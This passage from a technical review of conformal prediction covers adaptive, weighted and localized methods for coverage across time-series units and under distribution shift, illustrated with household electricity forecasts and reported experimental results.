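Each tracker brings its household's miss rate to 10% in the long run, but the guarantee allows many misses in a short record. Suppose all errors lie between 0 and 1 and the step size is η = 0.1. A household's margin starts at zero, never exceeds 1.09, and equals 0.1 times the number of misses beyond 10% of its outcomes. So the household can have at most 10.9 excess misses. Over 50 outcomes, that allows 15 misses, a rate of 30%, instead of the five that a 10% rate would give. (The general bound for group-conditional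 ACI is looser. With 100 groups of 50 outcomes each, it doesn't rule out any miss rate.) A step size of 0.5 would allow only seven misses over the same 50 outcomes, but each miss would then raise the margin by 45% of the largest possible error.

Separate trackers also adapt slowly. Suppose the supplier takes its margins from the pooled errors of all 100 households but keeps an adaptive level for each. A volatile household needs a margin of 4.93, which is the 99% quantile of the pooled errors, so its level has to fall from 0.10 to 0.01. With γ = 0.01, that takes nine excess misses. Coverage rises from 48% to about 80% in a month if the household's meter reports every day, but the same rise takes five months if it reports one day in five. In the second case, the household also has about 36 excess misses on days without a report before its level reaches 0.01.

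Household 37's own errors are the most relevant evidence about its margin, but there are few of them, and the many errors from other households may follow a different distribution. Liu and Xu (2026) face the same choice in *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals*, where they estimate the effects of policies. In one example, they predict what cigarette sales in California would have been without a tobacco-control law. They judge how far off this prediction might be from the errors the same method makes on 38 other states, rather than from California's own earlier errors. In their simulations, coverage was far too low for a test based on a unit's own past when errors became noisier after the policy began. Comparing across units avoids this problem but requires that California be no harder to predict than the other states.

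### Adjusting the level by rank

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2022), in *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments*, distinguish two kinds of coverage for a collection of time series. Cross-sectional coverage is the probability that the prediction interval for a randomly drawn unit contains its outcome at a given time. Longitudinal coverage is that probability for one particular unit, given its history.

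Cross-sectional coverage is easy to guarantee if the units are exchangeable, as when a hospital draws patients at random from its records. Each patient's daily readings can depend on one another in any way. To set the margin for a new patient's fifth day, the hospital ranks the model's errors on other patients' fifth days. But this method gives every patient the same margin on any given day, including a patient whose forecasts have been poor on eight of the last ten days.

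Temporal quantile adjustment (TQA) gives such a patient a lower level and hence a wider interval. The variant called TQA-B works as follows:

1. Average each patient's past errors, with each day counting 0.8 times as much as the day after it.
2. Rank the patients by this average, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. The rank serves as a prediction of how large the next error will be compared with other patients' errors.
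3. Lower the level for patients in the top tenth, and raise it slightly for everyone else so that the average level stays at 0.1.

With a target of 90%, the level is 0 for the patient with the highest rank, 0.05 at rank 0.95, about 0.105 at the median and 0.111 at the bottom. Lin and colleagues prove that average coverage is still at least 90% if the ranks are pure noise. The proof does not apply if the ranks do predict errors. In that case, they expect coverage to improve but do not guarantee it for each patient.

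The fixed budget limits how much TQA-B can help. Among the 100 households, a perfect ranking would put the ten volatile ones in the top tenth, with levels spread between 0 and 0.1. They need a level of 0.01, so their coverage would rise from 48% to only about 65%.

A second variant, TQA-E, gives each unit its own adaptive level without such a budget. It updates the level as ACI does, but applies it to the errors that other units had in the same round. A shock that affects all units therefore widens all their intervals at once, without waiting for each unit's own misses.

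LPCI (longitudinal predictive conformal inference) instead forecasts the errors. Batra, Mercuri and Khraishi proposed it in *Conformal Predictions for Longitudinal Data* (2023). As Tu and Giesecke describe it, a second model, trained on all units, predicts the quantiles of a unit's next error. Its inputs are the unit's recent errors and an identifier for the unit, so it can learn that errors persist and that household 37 is generally harder to forecast. For a 90% interval, the method tries several pairs of quantiles 90 percentage points apart, such as 2% and 92%, and uses the pair that gives the narrowest interval.

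TQA and LPCI both assume that the calibration units are exchangeable and that the outcome of the unit being forecast arrives after every round. A supplier whose customers differ in known ways and whose meters report irregularly cannot rely on either assumption.

### Giving similar units more weight

Tu and Giesecke developed weighted temporal quantile adjustment (W-TQA) for this case. It combines an adaptive level for each unit with weights that favour similar units. It sets the weights without the unit's own outcomes, but it needs the outcomes of other units, called peers, for the same round. For example, American stocks could serve as peers for Tokyo stocks, because the latest American trading session has closed by the time Tokyo opens. An electricity supplier could use the method to estimate today's consumption for households whose readings are late, but not to forecast tomorrow's, because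 the peers' errors for tomorrow do not exist yet.

For household 37, each round has six steps:

1. Average each household's features over all past rounds. The features might include the size of the home, the type of heating and typical consumption. These averages form the household's profile.
2. Measure the distance between household 37's profile and each peer's. This is the root-mean-square difference between their features, after dividing each feature by its standard deviation across households.
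3. Give each peer a similarity of exp(−distance²/(2h²)), where h is 0.6 in the experiments. A peer at distance 0.6 has a similarity of 0.61, and one at distance 2 has 0.004. Household 37 itself counts as 1. Divide all these numbers by their total to get weights.
4. Compute the peers' errors in this round and sort them. Add up the weights, starting with the smallest error, until the total reaches 1 − α_t, where α_t is household 37's current level. The error at which this happens is the margin. Household 37's own error is still unknown, so count it as infinite.
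5. If only the infinite error would bring the total to 1 − α_t, use the largest peer error instead. This is the fallback, and it keeps the interval finite.
6. If household 37's outcome becomes known, update its level as in ACI. Otherwise, leave the level unchanged.

Three peers are far too few for 90% coverage, so the example below uses a target of 60%. Household 37 and its peers A and B are steady, while peer C has an electric car.

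| | Distance | Similarity | Weight | Error | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer A | 0.2 | 0.946 | 0.329 | 1.2 | 0.329 |
| Peer B | 0.3 | 0.882 | 0.307 | 1.8 | 0.637 |
| Peer C | 1.5 | 0.044 | 0.015 | 5.0 | 0.652 |
| Household 37 | 0 | 1 | 0.348 | unknown | 1 |

The running total first reaches 0.60 at peer B, so the margin is 1.8 kilowatt-hours. With equal weights of 0.25, the total would be only 0.50 at peer B and would reach 0.60 at peer C, so the margin would be 5.0 kilowatt-hours.

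Now suppose the interval for household 37 misses twice, the step size is 0.05, and the peers' errors stay the same. Each miss lowers the level by 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. After the first miss, the level is 0.37 and the required total is 0.63, so the margin is still 1.8. After the second, the required total is 0.66, which the three peers cannot reach. ACI would then give an infinite interval, but W-TQA uses the largest peer error, 5.0, as the margin.

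### The cost of unsuitable peers

Weighting helps only if the favoured peers' errors behave like household 37's. Tu and Giesecke apply a general result on weighted conformal prediction to bound the probability of a miss in a given round:

P(miss | past) ≤ α̃_t + Σ w_k d_k.

Here α̃_t is the level in use, raised if necessary to the point where the fallback applies, and w_k is the weight of peer k. The mismatch d_k is the total variation distance between the joint distributions of all errors before and after household 37 and peer k swap their errors. It is 0 if the two households are interchangeable and at most 1 otherwise.

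In the example, suppose d_k is 0.05 for peers A and B and 0.8 for peer C. With the similarity weights, the mismatch adds 0.044 to the target miss probability of 40%, so the bound is 44%. With equal weights, it adds 0.225, so the bound is 62.5%.

The supplier cannot calculate this sum, because the data do not determine d_k. To prove this, Tu and Giesecke construct two situations that look identical until household 37's outcome arrives. In both, a coin toss decides whether the peers all have an error of 1 today or all have an error of 5. In the first situation, household 37 has the same error as its peers. In the second, it has an error of 5 when they have 1, and an error of 1 when they have 5. The method sets its margin to the peers' common error in both situations, so it never misses in the first but misses half the time in the second. Past outcomes do not help unless the supplier assumes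 that today's relationship between the households resembles yesterday's.

W-TQA therefore assumes that units with similar profiles have similar errors. Tu and Giesecke checked how plausible this is by comparing the distance between two units' profiles with the later difference between their error distributions. The rank correlation was 0.34 for American stocks, 0.21 for items in a shop and 0.10 for households' electricity use. The nearest peers thus had more similar errors on average in all three cases, but a household's profile was a poor guide to its error distribution.

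The adaptive level can correct a persistent mismatch, but only as outcomes arrive. Its long-run guarantee also requires that the unit's error exceed all its peers' errors less than 10% of the time, because the finite fallback interval can miss, unlike an infinite one. In the three data sets just mentioned, the unit's error exceeded all its peers' errors in 0.2% to 0.4% of cases. Even when this requirement is met, with γ = 0.01 and 50 known outcomes, the guarantee only limits the average miss probability to about 34%. The peers can improve W-TQA's actual coverage but not this worst-case limit.

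### Tests on stocks, shop items and households

Tu and Giesecke tested the method with a target of 90% and a step size of 0.01, randomly dividing each data set into peers and test units 30 times.

| Forecasts | Peers | Test units | Rounds | Outcomes revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly returns of US stocks | 395 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| Daily sales of shop items | 454 | 194 | 600 | 20% |
| Half-hourly household electricity use | 280 | 120 | 600 | 20% |
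| Daily returns of Tokyo stocks, with US stocks as peers | 386 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The next table shows tail coverage, which is the average coverage of the worst-covered tenth of test units. "One margin" means split conformal prediction on the peers' errors in each round, with the same margin for every test unit. "Separate levels" combines an adaptive level for each unit with equal weights for all peers, which is the update used in TQA-E. The last row shows the tail coverage that chance alone would produce if every unit had a true coverage of 90%.

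| | US stocks | Shop items | Households | Tokyo stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One margin | 63.6% | 57.9% | 64.6% | 72.7% |
| TQA-B | 71.3% | 69.0% | 75.1% | 76.3% |
| LPCI, simplified | 66.5% | 64.5% | 57.5% | 72.1% |
| Similarity weights only | 77.2% | 69.7% | 76.3% | 82.6% |
| Separate levels | 81.3% | 82.7% | 83.6% | 82.4% |
| W-TQA | 84.8% | 84.7% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Chance baseline | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 84.5% |

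For US stocks, average coverage was 90.4% with one margin and 92.6% with W-TQA, so the averages show little of the difference in tail coverage. W-TQA's intervals were 8% wider. Its tail coverage was still 2.8 points below the chance baseline, and this understates the remaining gap, because if all stocks shared a true coverage of 92.6%, chance would lower tail coverage only to about 90.5%.

Most of the improvement for shop items and households came from the separate levels. For households, adding similarity weights raised tail coverage by another 2.2 points but made the intervals 14% wider. Average coverage also rose, from 92.4% to 93.5%, so some of the gain in the tails may come from intervals being wider overall. For shop items, W-TQA's intervals were slightly narrower than those from either separate levels or one margin. The LPCI results are weaker evidence about the original method, because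 Tu and Giesecke replaced its random forest with a simpler model to save computing time.

The value of the weights depends on how much feedback there is, as tail coverage for the US stocks shows.

| Outcomes revealed | Separate levels | W-TQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 77.2% |
| 20% | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 86.8% |
| 60% | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| 100% | 88.4% | 89.0% |

Similar peers are the only source of information about a particular stock when there is no feedback. With full feedback, nearly all of the improvement comes from the stock's own outcomes, and the weights add 0.6 points. Both methods then exceed the chance baseline of 87.6% because they widen a stock's intervals after misses that happen by chance.

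Simulations with a small, unusual group show why exchangeable peers matter. The peers were 440 ordinary units and 30 unusual ones, while all 30 test units were unusual. In the hardest version, one global margin gave 74.6% coverage on average and 50.2% in the tail, even though every outcome was revealed. Separate levels raised coverage to 81.5% and 72.9%, but 60 rounds were too few for the levels to adjust fully. W-TQA reached 92.2% and 82.8%, with intervals 49% wider than the global margin's.

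A better forecasting model made this problem worse. When Tu and Giesecke replaced the model with the true conditional mean, the typical forecast error fell by 36%, but tail coverage with one margin fell from 50.2% to 33.9%. Errors shrank more for ordinary units than for unusual ones, so a margin based mainly on ordinary units became too narrow for the unusual ones. W-TQA's tail coverage fell only to 79.3%.

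The weights in these tests used information that a real supplier might lack. The profiles of stocks, shop items and households included statistics such as the average and standard deviation of past outcomes, taken from an initial period (83 days for the households) in which every outcome was known. A newly connected household would have only its other features, such as the size of the home. In these three data sets, the peers' outcomes also occurred at the same time as the test units' outcomes, which the experiment withheld. Only the Tokyo test included peers whose outcomes would really be known before those of the test units. There, W-TQA had almost the same tail coverage with American peers (85.8%) as with Japanese ones (86.7%), so peers from another market can be nearly as useful.

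### Batteries from a new batch

In *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises*, Liu (2026) used weights without an adaptive level to forecast how batteries lose capacity. The laboratory data covered about 100,000 charge-discharge cycles in total from 124 lithium iron phosphate cells. The cells came from three batches with different fast-charging procedures. The model predicted each cell's capacity at the next cycle as a share of its initial capacity.

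The weight of each past error was the product of four factors:

- Similarity between the two cells' features early in life. The most similar cell in the calibration data always counted fully.
- Batch. An error from another batch counted 0.3 times as much.
- Stage of ageing. An error counted 0.999 times as much for each cycle of difference in age.
- Balance. No cell could contribute more total weight than the median cell, so long-lived cells did not dominate.

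If the known errors' total weight is below 9, the method defers by issuing an infinite interval. The weighted quantile counts the new case as 1, so the known errors make up 90% of the total only if their weights add up to at least 9. With equal weights, this is the usual minimum of nine calibration scores.

In random divisions of the cells, the weights helped. The table shows the median of five divisions, each with 25 test cells.

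| | One margin | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Coverage of the cell at the 10th percentile | 75.0% | 83.0% |
| Coverage of the worst cell | 64.2% | 69.4% |
| Cells with coverage below 85% | 28% | 16% |

The margin grew by about a tenth. Separate margins for each batch did almost as well at the 10th percentile, with 82.5% coverage, but coverage in the worst cell was 63.1%. The results varied considerably between divisions, and in one of the five, the weights lowered coverage at the 10th percentile.

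Liu then calibrated on two batches from 2017 and tested on one from 2018, which had a different charging procedure. Average coverage was 79.9% with one margin, and the weights reduced it to 57.5%. The 2017 cells that most resembled the new ones early in life did not have similar errors. Coverage fell further as the weights concentrated on the nearest cells, reaching 51.0% when they relied on effectively one cell. With absolute instead of relative capacity, the weights hardly changed coverage, which was 80.5% with them and 81.0% without. So the harm from unsuitable peers can depend on how the forecaster measures the outcome.

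The deferral rule never took effect in these tests, even when coverage was 57.5%. Each cell contributed hundreds of cycles, which kept the total weight above 9 even though errors from neighbouring cycles of the same cell carry much the same information. Liu suggests basing the rule on the effective number of batteries instead. That would catch cases with too few similar batteries, but a battery from a new batch can resemble many old ones and still behave differently. The test cells' own capacity measurements would have exposed the mismatch within a few dozen cycles, but the method did not use them to correct the margin.

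### When outcomes go missing

Feedback can correct a margin only if the known outcomes are representative of the unknown ones. Suppose household 37's meter reports on 20% of days, and 10% of the reported outcomes are misses. The true miss rate across all days could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the other 80% of days had a miss, to 82%, if all of them did.

If a share π of outcomes is known and a share m of those are misses, the overall miss rate lies between πm and πm + 1 − π. Tu and Giesecke prove that the observed data cannot narrow this range. For any miss rate within it, they construct a situation that would produce the same observations. More rounds of the same kind don't help, because the share of unknown outcomes stays the same.

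The usual approach is to assume that outcomes go missing completely at random, meaning that every outcome is equally likely to be seen, whatever its value. The miss rate among the known outcomes then has the same expected value as the overall miss rate. The assumption is plausible if the supplier reads a random fifth of its meters each day, but not if meters lose their connection in the cold spells that also cause large errors. If half the outcomes are known and the miss rate is 10% among those but 30% among the rest, the true miss rate is 20%. The adaptive level would not change, because the miss rate it responds to matches the 10% target.

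To test how much this matters, Tu and Giesecke made the chance of seeing a round's outcomes depend on the size of the errors, ranging from about 12% to 88% and averaging 50%. W-TQA's tail coverage was 87.0% for US stocks, 86.1% for shop items and 86.5% for households when large errors were more likely to be hidden, and 87.5%, 87.6% and 86.2% when they were more likely to be visible. The method was therefore fairly robust, but they hid or revealed all units' outcomes together, based on the average error in that round. They did not test the case where a household's readings disappear whenever its own consumption is unusual, which would bias its level more directly.

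### When only hits reveal the outcome

In some applications, the prediction determines whether the outcome becomes known. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) uses document retrieval as an example. A user can point out the document they want only if it is in the set of results. Otherwise, the feedback shows that the set missed the document, but not which document it was or what it scored.

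If a system records only the scores below its margin and recalibrates on them, its sets will get smaller and smaller. Suppose its margin starts at the 90% quantile of all scores. The 90% quantile of the recorded scores is the 81% quantile of all scores, so recalibrating lowers coverage to 81%. Two more rounds lower it to 73% and then 66%. A method that adjusts the margin directly avoids this shrinkage, because its updates depend only on whether there was a miss.

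Ge and colleagues proved that their method has low regret compared with the best possible conformal predictor, but their guarantee requires independent data from one distribution. Yang, Kim and Park dropped that requirement in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026). They treat choosing a cut-off for the prediction set as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and sees only what the chosen machine pays. Each possible cut-off is one machine.

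The system has more information than the gambler. After a hit, it observes the true label and can work out which other cut-offs would also have included it. After a miss, every smaller set can be ruled out too, but there is no way to tell how much larger the set should have been. The method uses this information to estimate each cut-off's loss, then chooses a cut-off at random, giving higher probability to those with lower estimated losses.

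For a 90% target, Yang and colleagues set the loss at 0.91 for a miss and 0.19 for a hit, plus a small adjustment that favours smaller sets. A set containing every possible label never misses, so each miss adds about 0.72 more loss than that set would. A method whose average regret shrinks to zero therefore cannot keep missing often. But the adjustment for set size becomes negligible over a long run, so the guarantee limits the number of misses but not the size of the sets. In experiments on classification and regression, the miss rate approached the target with sets of moderate size, comparable to those of MVP with full feedback.

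This guarantee applies to the whole sequence of searches. To guarantee coverage for each user, the system would need a separate learner per user, and each learner would have to try out cut-offs on that user's few searches.

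## Can the margin follow the features of a case and a changing mix of cases?

An adaptive level for household 37 widens its intervals only after misses. But the supplier has the weather forecast, so it could widen the interval before a freezing day. Before any new outcomes arrive, it may also know that next winter's weather or customers will differ from those in the calibration data.

### Scores that allow for difficulty

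One way to use the forecast is to adjust the score for how hard each day is to predict. Suppose household 37's errors have a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt-hour on mild days and 3 on cold days, and one day in ten is cold. The supplier's model estimates a higher standard deviation for cold days, but only 2, because it was trained on few of them.

If the supplier divides each error by this estimate, the scores have a standard deviation of 1 on mild days and 1.5 on cold ones. The margin for 90% coverage overall is then 1.73, so the intervals are ±1.73 on mild days and ±3.46 on cold days.

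In conformalized quantile regression, a model with the same flaw would place its 5% and 95% quantiles 1.645 kilowatt-hours below and above the forecast on mild days, and 3.29 on cold days. Calibration would then move both quantiles outwards by the same 0.09 kilowatt-hours on every day.

| | Mild days: interval | Coverage | Cold days: interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global margin | ±1.93 | 95% | ±1.93 | 48% |
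| Scaled score | ±1.73 | 92% | ±3.46 | 75% |
| Quantile regression | ±1.74 | 92% | ±3.38 | 74% |
| Needed for 90% | ±1.645 | 90% | ±4.93 | 90% |

Both methods remove more than half of the shortfall on cold days. They can't remove the rest because calibration sets a single number for all days, and nine tenths of the scores come from mild days. Cold days need a scaled margin of 2.47, but using it on mild days would make their intervals much too wide.

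A better model of difficulty would close the gap, but the supplier can't be sure of having one. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) point out in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* that improved scores come with at most weak guarantees of coverage at each input. These guarantees hold only in the limit of large samples, and coverage approaches the guaranteed level slowly as the sample grows.

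### Fitting the margin as a function of the features

Gibbs and colleagues replace the single correction with a function of the features. They start from another way of writing 90% coverage at every input: for every weighting function f, the average of

f(x) × (hit − 0.9)

is zero, where "hit" is 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 if it does not. No useful method can achieve this for every f, so they require it only for a class of functions that the forecaster chooses in advance.

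If the class contains only constants, the requirement is marginal coverage. Functions that equal 1 inside a named group and 0 outside it give group-conditional coverage. A function can also describe a covariate shift. If f is five times as large on cold days as on mild ones, coverage must still be 90% if the ratio of cold days to mild days rose fivefold.

The method works as follows:

1. Choose the form of the margin, such as a constant plus a multiple of the temperature.
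2. Take a candidate value for the new outcome, compute its score and add it to the n calibration scores.
3. Fit the margin to all n + 1 scores by minimising the total pinball loss.
4. Accept the candidate if its score is no larger than the fitted margin for the new case.
5. Repeat with other candidates to find where the interval ends.

Minimising the loss makes coverage balance at 90% when weighted by each feature in the margin, as it does with the group terms of Jung and colleagues. Including the new case in the fit serves the same purpose as the n + 1 in split conformal prediction. Jung and colleagues fit only the calibration scores, and Gibbs and colleagues found in simulations that this method could under-cover severely even with samples that seemed large.

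The guarantee is only as detailed as the chosen class. If a third of days are at 15 °C, a third at 5 °C and a third at −5 °C, and the margin is a straight-line function of temperature, then coverage of 88%, 94% and 88% respectively would satisfy the guarantee. The average is 90% and would stay there if the mix shifted to one third of days at 5 °C and two thirds at −5 °C. But a month spent entirely at −5 °C would have 88% coverage, because no straight-line weighting that is never negative can give weight only to the coldest days.

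A richer class rules out more of these gaps but can make the intervals wider. For a list of named groups, coverage in each group is at least 90% and at most 90% + G/((n + 1)p), where G is the number of groups, n is the number of calibration cases and p is the group's share of cases. With 1,000 calibration cases and five groups, coverage in a group with a tenth of the cases is between 90% and 95%. With 20 groups, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules out very wide intervals. A randomised version of the method has exactly 90% coverage in every group.

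Kernel methods use a much larger class of functions, built from smooth bumps centred on the data points. Without some restriction, the fitted margin could bend upwards at the new case to meet any candidate score, so the method would accept every value. Gibbs and colleagues therefore penalise functions that bend too sharply. Coverage is then no longer exactly 90% under every shift in the class, but the method estimates the coverage under each one. In a simulated example with two shifts, these estimates closely matched the observed coverage.

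Kernel versions are slow because they refit the margin for each candidate score. The solution changes in straight-line pieces as that score rises, so the algorithm in *SpeedCP* (Liu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) computes only the points where the slope changes. *SpeedCP* reports a 40-fold speedup over the original method and intervals that are 30% shorter, helped by a more thorough search for the right degree of smoothness.

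### Combining similar days with an online update

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution, but the days in a household's record rarely are. Localized conformal prediction, which gives more weight to past cases with similar features, also relies on exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the method must adjust the level for each candidate outcome, because a plain weighted quantile does not guarantee average coverage.

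Lai and Raskutti (2026), in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, use feedback to make that adjustment. Tu and Giesecke gave more weight to similar units, whereas this method gives more weight to similar moments in a series' own past. In each round, it does the following:

1. Take the scores from a recent window, such as the last 200 rounds.
2. Give each one a weight of exp(−distance/h), where the distance is between its features and those of the present case. Divide the weights by their total.
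3. Set the margin to the 1 − α_t quantile of the weighted scores.
4. After the outcome, update the level as in ACI, but never let it go below 0 or above 1.

The next table shows five past days, with h = 5 °C and a target of 60% to keep the example small. The third column gives the weights for a forecast at −5 °C, and the fourth gives the weights for a forecast at 9 °C.

| Temperature | Error | Weight for −5 °C | Weight for 9 °C |
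|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 8 °C | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 6 °C | 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| −6 °C | 3.0 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| −4 °C | 4.0 | 0.44 | 0.03 |

The running total of the weights first reaches 0.6 at an error of 4.0 for the cold day and 1.0 for the mild day. Equal weights would give a margin of 1.5 on both days.

The limits on the level keep the intervals finite, but they weaken the guarantee. Each miss at a level of 0 adds 0.9 to the excess of misses, and later updates do not make up for it. Long-run coverage reaches the target only if such misses are rare enough, which the supplier can check by adding up how far each update would have pushed the level past its limits. The guarantee also applies only to the whole record, not to cold days separately.

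A second version, OLCP-Hedge, runs several copies with different values of h and picks one at random in each round. It favours copies with narrow intervals but penalises excess misses. Its guarantee assumes some fixed mixture of the copies has an expected miss rate of at most 10% in every round. The assumption fails whenever all the copies miss together, as they do when an error exceeds every score in the window. Lai and Raskutti acknowledge the assumption is strong and suggest adding a more cautious copy.

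In a simulation where the noise depended on the previous value, ACI's intervals had almost the same width everywhere and under-covered where the noise was high. The localized method's intervals were wider there but 4% narrower than ACI's on average. When the noise was constant, they were 1% wider than ACI's, since there was no variation in noise for the weights to capture.

Lai and Raskutti also tested the methods on electricity transfers between two Australian states, flu-related visits to US doctors and the volatility of five exchange-traded funds. ACI and OLCP-Hedge both had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 90%, but OLCP-Hedge's intervals were 9% narrower for electricity, 17% narrower for flu visits and 5% narrower for the funds. The flu figure is the least certain, because the test covered only 262 weeks.

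For the funds, they also compared calm and turbulent days, defined as those in the lowest and highest quarters of the VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect US shares to be. Widths are in percentage points of daily return.

| | Calm days: coverage | Width | Turbulent days: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent scores, equal weights | 92.5% | 2.04 | 85.4% | 3.84 |
| Similarity weights only | 92.0% | 1.90 | 84.6% | 3.36 |
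| ACI | 91.3% | 1.85 | 89.0% | 4.35 |
| Weights and online update | 91.2% | 1.83 | 89.0% | 4.00 |

The improvement in coverage on turbulent days came from the online update. Similarity weights alone did slightly worse on those days than equal weights, and adding them to ACI left coverage unchanged but made the intervals 8% narrower. The choice of features may be one reason the weights didn't improve coverage. Of the 31 features that determined similarity, one was the VIX and the other 30 were the fund's own recent volatility. Lai and Raskutti note that the method depends on informative features and a suitable measure of distance.

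### When the mix changes before any outcomes arrive

An online update cannot help a supplier that must set its margins before winter begins. Suppose one in ten days in the calibration data was cold, but half the days this winter will be cold. With the global margin of 1.93, coverage would fall to 71%.

A 2019 method by Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues weights each calibration case by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the case's features in the new setting divided by their probability in the old one (as restated by Correia and Louizos, 2025, in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*). A cold day gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a mild day gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. With these weights, the margin rises to 3.85 and average coverage returns to 90%.

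That average again combines almost 100% coverage on mild days with 80% on cold ones. The unequal weights also make the margin less precise. With 1,000 calibration days, the weighted quantile is about as reliable as one from 360 equally weighted days.

The supplier also has to know the likelihood ratios or estimate them from a sample of new inputs. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, avoid this requirement when the new setting contains the same subpopulations as before, but in unknown proportions. They train a classifier to estimate the probability λ_k that a case belongs to subpopulation k. The margin is the smallest q for which

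Σ λ_k × (number of scores in k that are at most q)/(n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where n_k is the number of calibration cases in subpopulation k.

For example, the supplier may not know whether a new customer has an electric car, but the classifier gives a 70% probability that they do. If errors have a standard deviation of 3 with a car and 1 without, then with plenty of calibration data the margin is 4.40. It would be 4.93 for a customer who certainly has a car and 1.645 for one who certainly doesn't.

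Wang and colleagues prove that average coverage is at least 90% if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. It is also enough to meet a weaker condition, that in each possible mixture the probabilities are right on average among cases with the same prediction. This condition is still hard to meet when the features don't identify the subpopulation. For example, if half of the customers with certain features in the training data had cars, the classifier gives all such customers a 50% probability of having one. That probability is too low in a new district where all of them have cars.

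Another version averages the probabilities over a batch of new cases and uses one margin for the whole batch. The classifier then only has to estimate the overall mix correctly, but the hardest cases no longer get wider intervals than the rest.

The experiments tested both versions on photographs, with the classes divided into 26 or 15 subpopulations, and used 100 random mixtures of these subpopulations. The table shows one image model's average coverage and its standard deviation across mixtures, for a target of 90%. In a strong shift, a few subpopulations dominate each mixture.

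| | Standard margin | Classifier, each case | Classifier, whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 subpopulations, strong shift | 90.5% ± 2.6 | 91.0% ± 0.9 | 91.2% ± 0.6 |
| 26 subpopulations, mild shift | 89.9% ± 1.1 | 91.0% ± 0.4 | 91.2% ± 0.3 |
| 15 subpopulations, strong shift | 90.2% ± 2.4 | 90.0% ± 0.5 | 90.1% ± 0.3 |

The classifier made coverage much steadier from one mixture to the next. Using the margin of the hardest subpopulation for everyone also kept coverage above the target, but it made the prediction sets far too large. Each coverage figure is an average over all the cases in a mixture, so coverage could still have been low for a hard subpopulation.

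When the subpopulations are unrecorded, Wang and colleagues keep only the calibration cases most similar to the new case, judged by a neural network's internal representations, and weight them by that similarity. This method has no coverage guarantee, and in the image tests it reduced the variation between mixtures less than the classifier did. A setting controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. In some tests they tuned it separately for each coverage target, which a forecaster without new outcomes could not do.

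They used the same weights to detect false answers from the language model Llama 3 8B, aiming to flag a chosen share of them. The test mixed general-knowledge questions with mathematics problems in varying proportions. Both the standard and weighted cut-offs came close to the chosen share on average, but the weighted cut-off's results varied less between mixtures. The share of false answers flagged does not show how many correct answers the detector also flagged.

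### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Weighting by features cannot correct for a change in how outcomes depend on those features. If many households install heat pumps but temperatures stay the same, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the weights change nothing.

Some methods try to infer the missing information from the model itself. When a model classifies a new image, the score of the true label is unknown, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all possible labels. Correia and Louizos use this range to bound the change in coverage, then choose calibration weights that minimize the bound. They caution that the bound can be loose when nothing is known about the shift, and that coverage cannot be guaranteed for arbitrary new data.

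Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on new images, using the classifier's predictions as labels. Their lower bound on coverage depends on the classifier's loss on the old data and on a limit on how much each class can change. In their image tests, the method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets. The margin comes out too small when the classifier is confidently wrong, because its incorrect labels then get low scores.

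Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that this problem has no general solution. They consider a method that must have 90% coverage for every class, given unlimited labelled data from the old setting and unlimited unlabelled data from the new one. They compare two situations, illustrated here with scans from a new hospital.

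1. A tenth of the scans show pattern A and another tenth show pattern B. In the first situation, all patients with pattern B have a certain disease, and nobody else does. In the second, all patients with pattern A have it too.
2. The scans look the same in both situations, and so do the data from the old hospital. A method without new labels must therefore produce the same prediction sets.
3. To cover 90% of the patients with the disease in the second situation, the method must include the disease for at least 80% of scans with pattern A, even if it includes it for every scan with pattern B.
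4. In the first situation, none of those patients has the disease, so the sets are larger than necessary.

Collecting more scans without diagnoses would not help. A method could still list every disease for everyone, but that would give doctors no information. The result does not rule out methods that assume a particular kind of shift, such as covariate shift or a change only in how common each class is. In a simulation where only the class frequencies changed, separate margins for each class, set on the old data, kept coverage close to 90% in every class.

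Han and colleagues also compared a single margin with separate margins for each class under real shifts, and set both on the old data. In the table, each arrow goes from the result with a single margin to the result with separate margins, and tail coverage refers to classes instead of units.

| Shift | Overall coverage | Tail coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 88.1% → 88.1% | 73.5% → 81.0% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
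| Human actions, another data set | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Photographs, corrupted | 83.8% → 82.4% | 56.4% → 70.6% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Clip art to photographs | 98.1% → 97.4% | 81.5% → 89.3% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 97.2% → 94.5% | 86.9% → 78.0% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

Separate margins helped in three cases, made no difference in one, and in another lowered tail coverage and nearly tripled the size of the sets. Nothing in the old margins showed which would happen.

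### Using a small labelled sample

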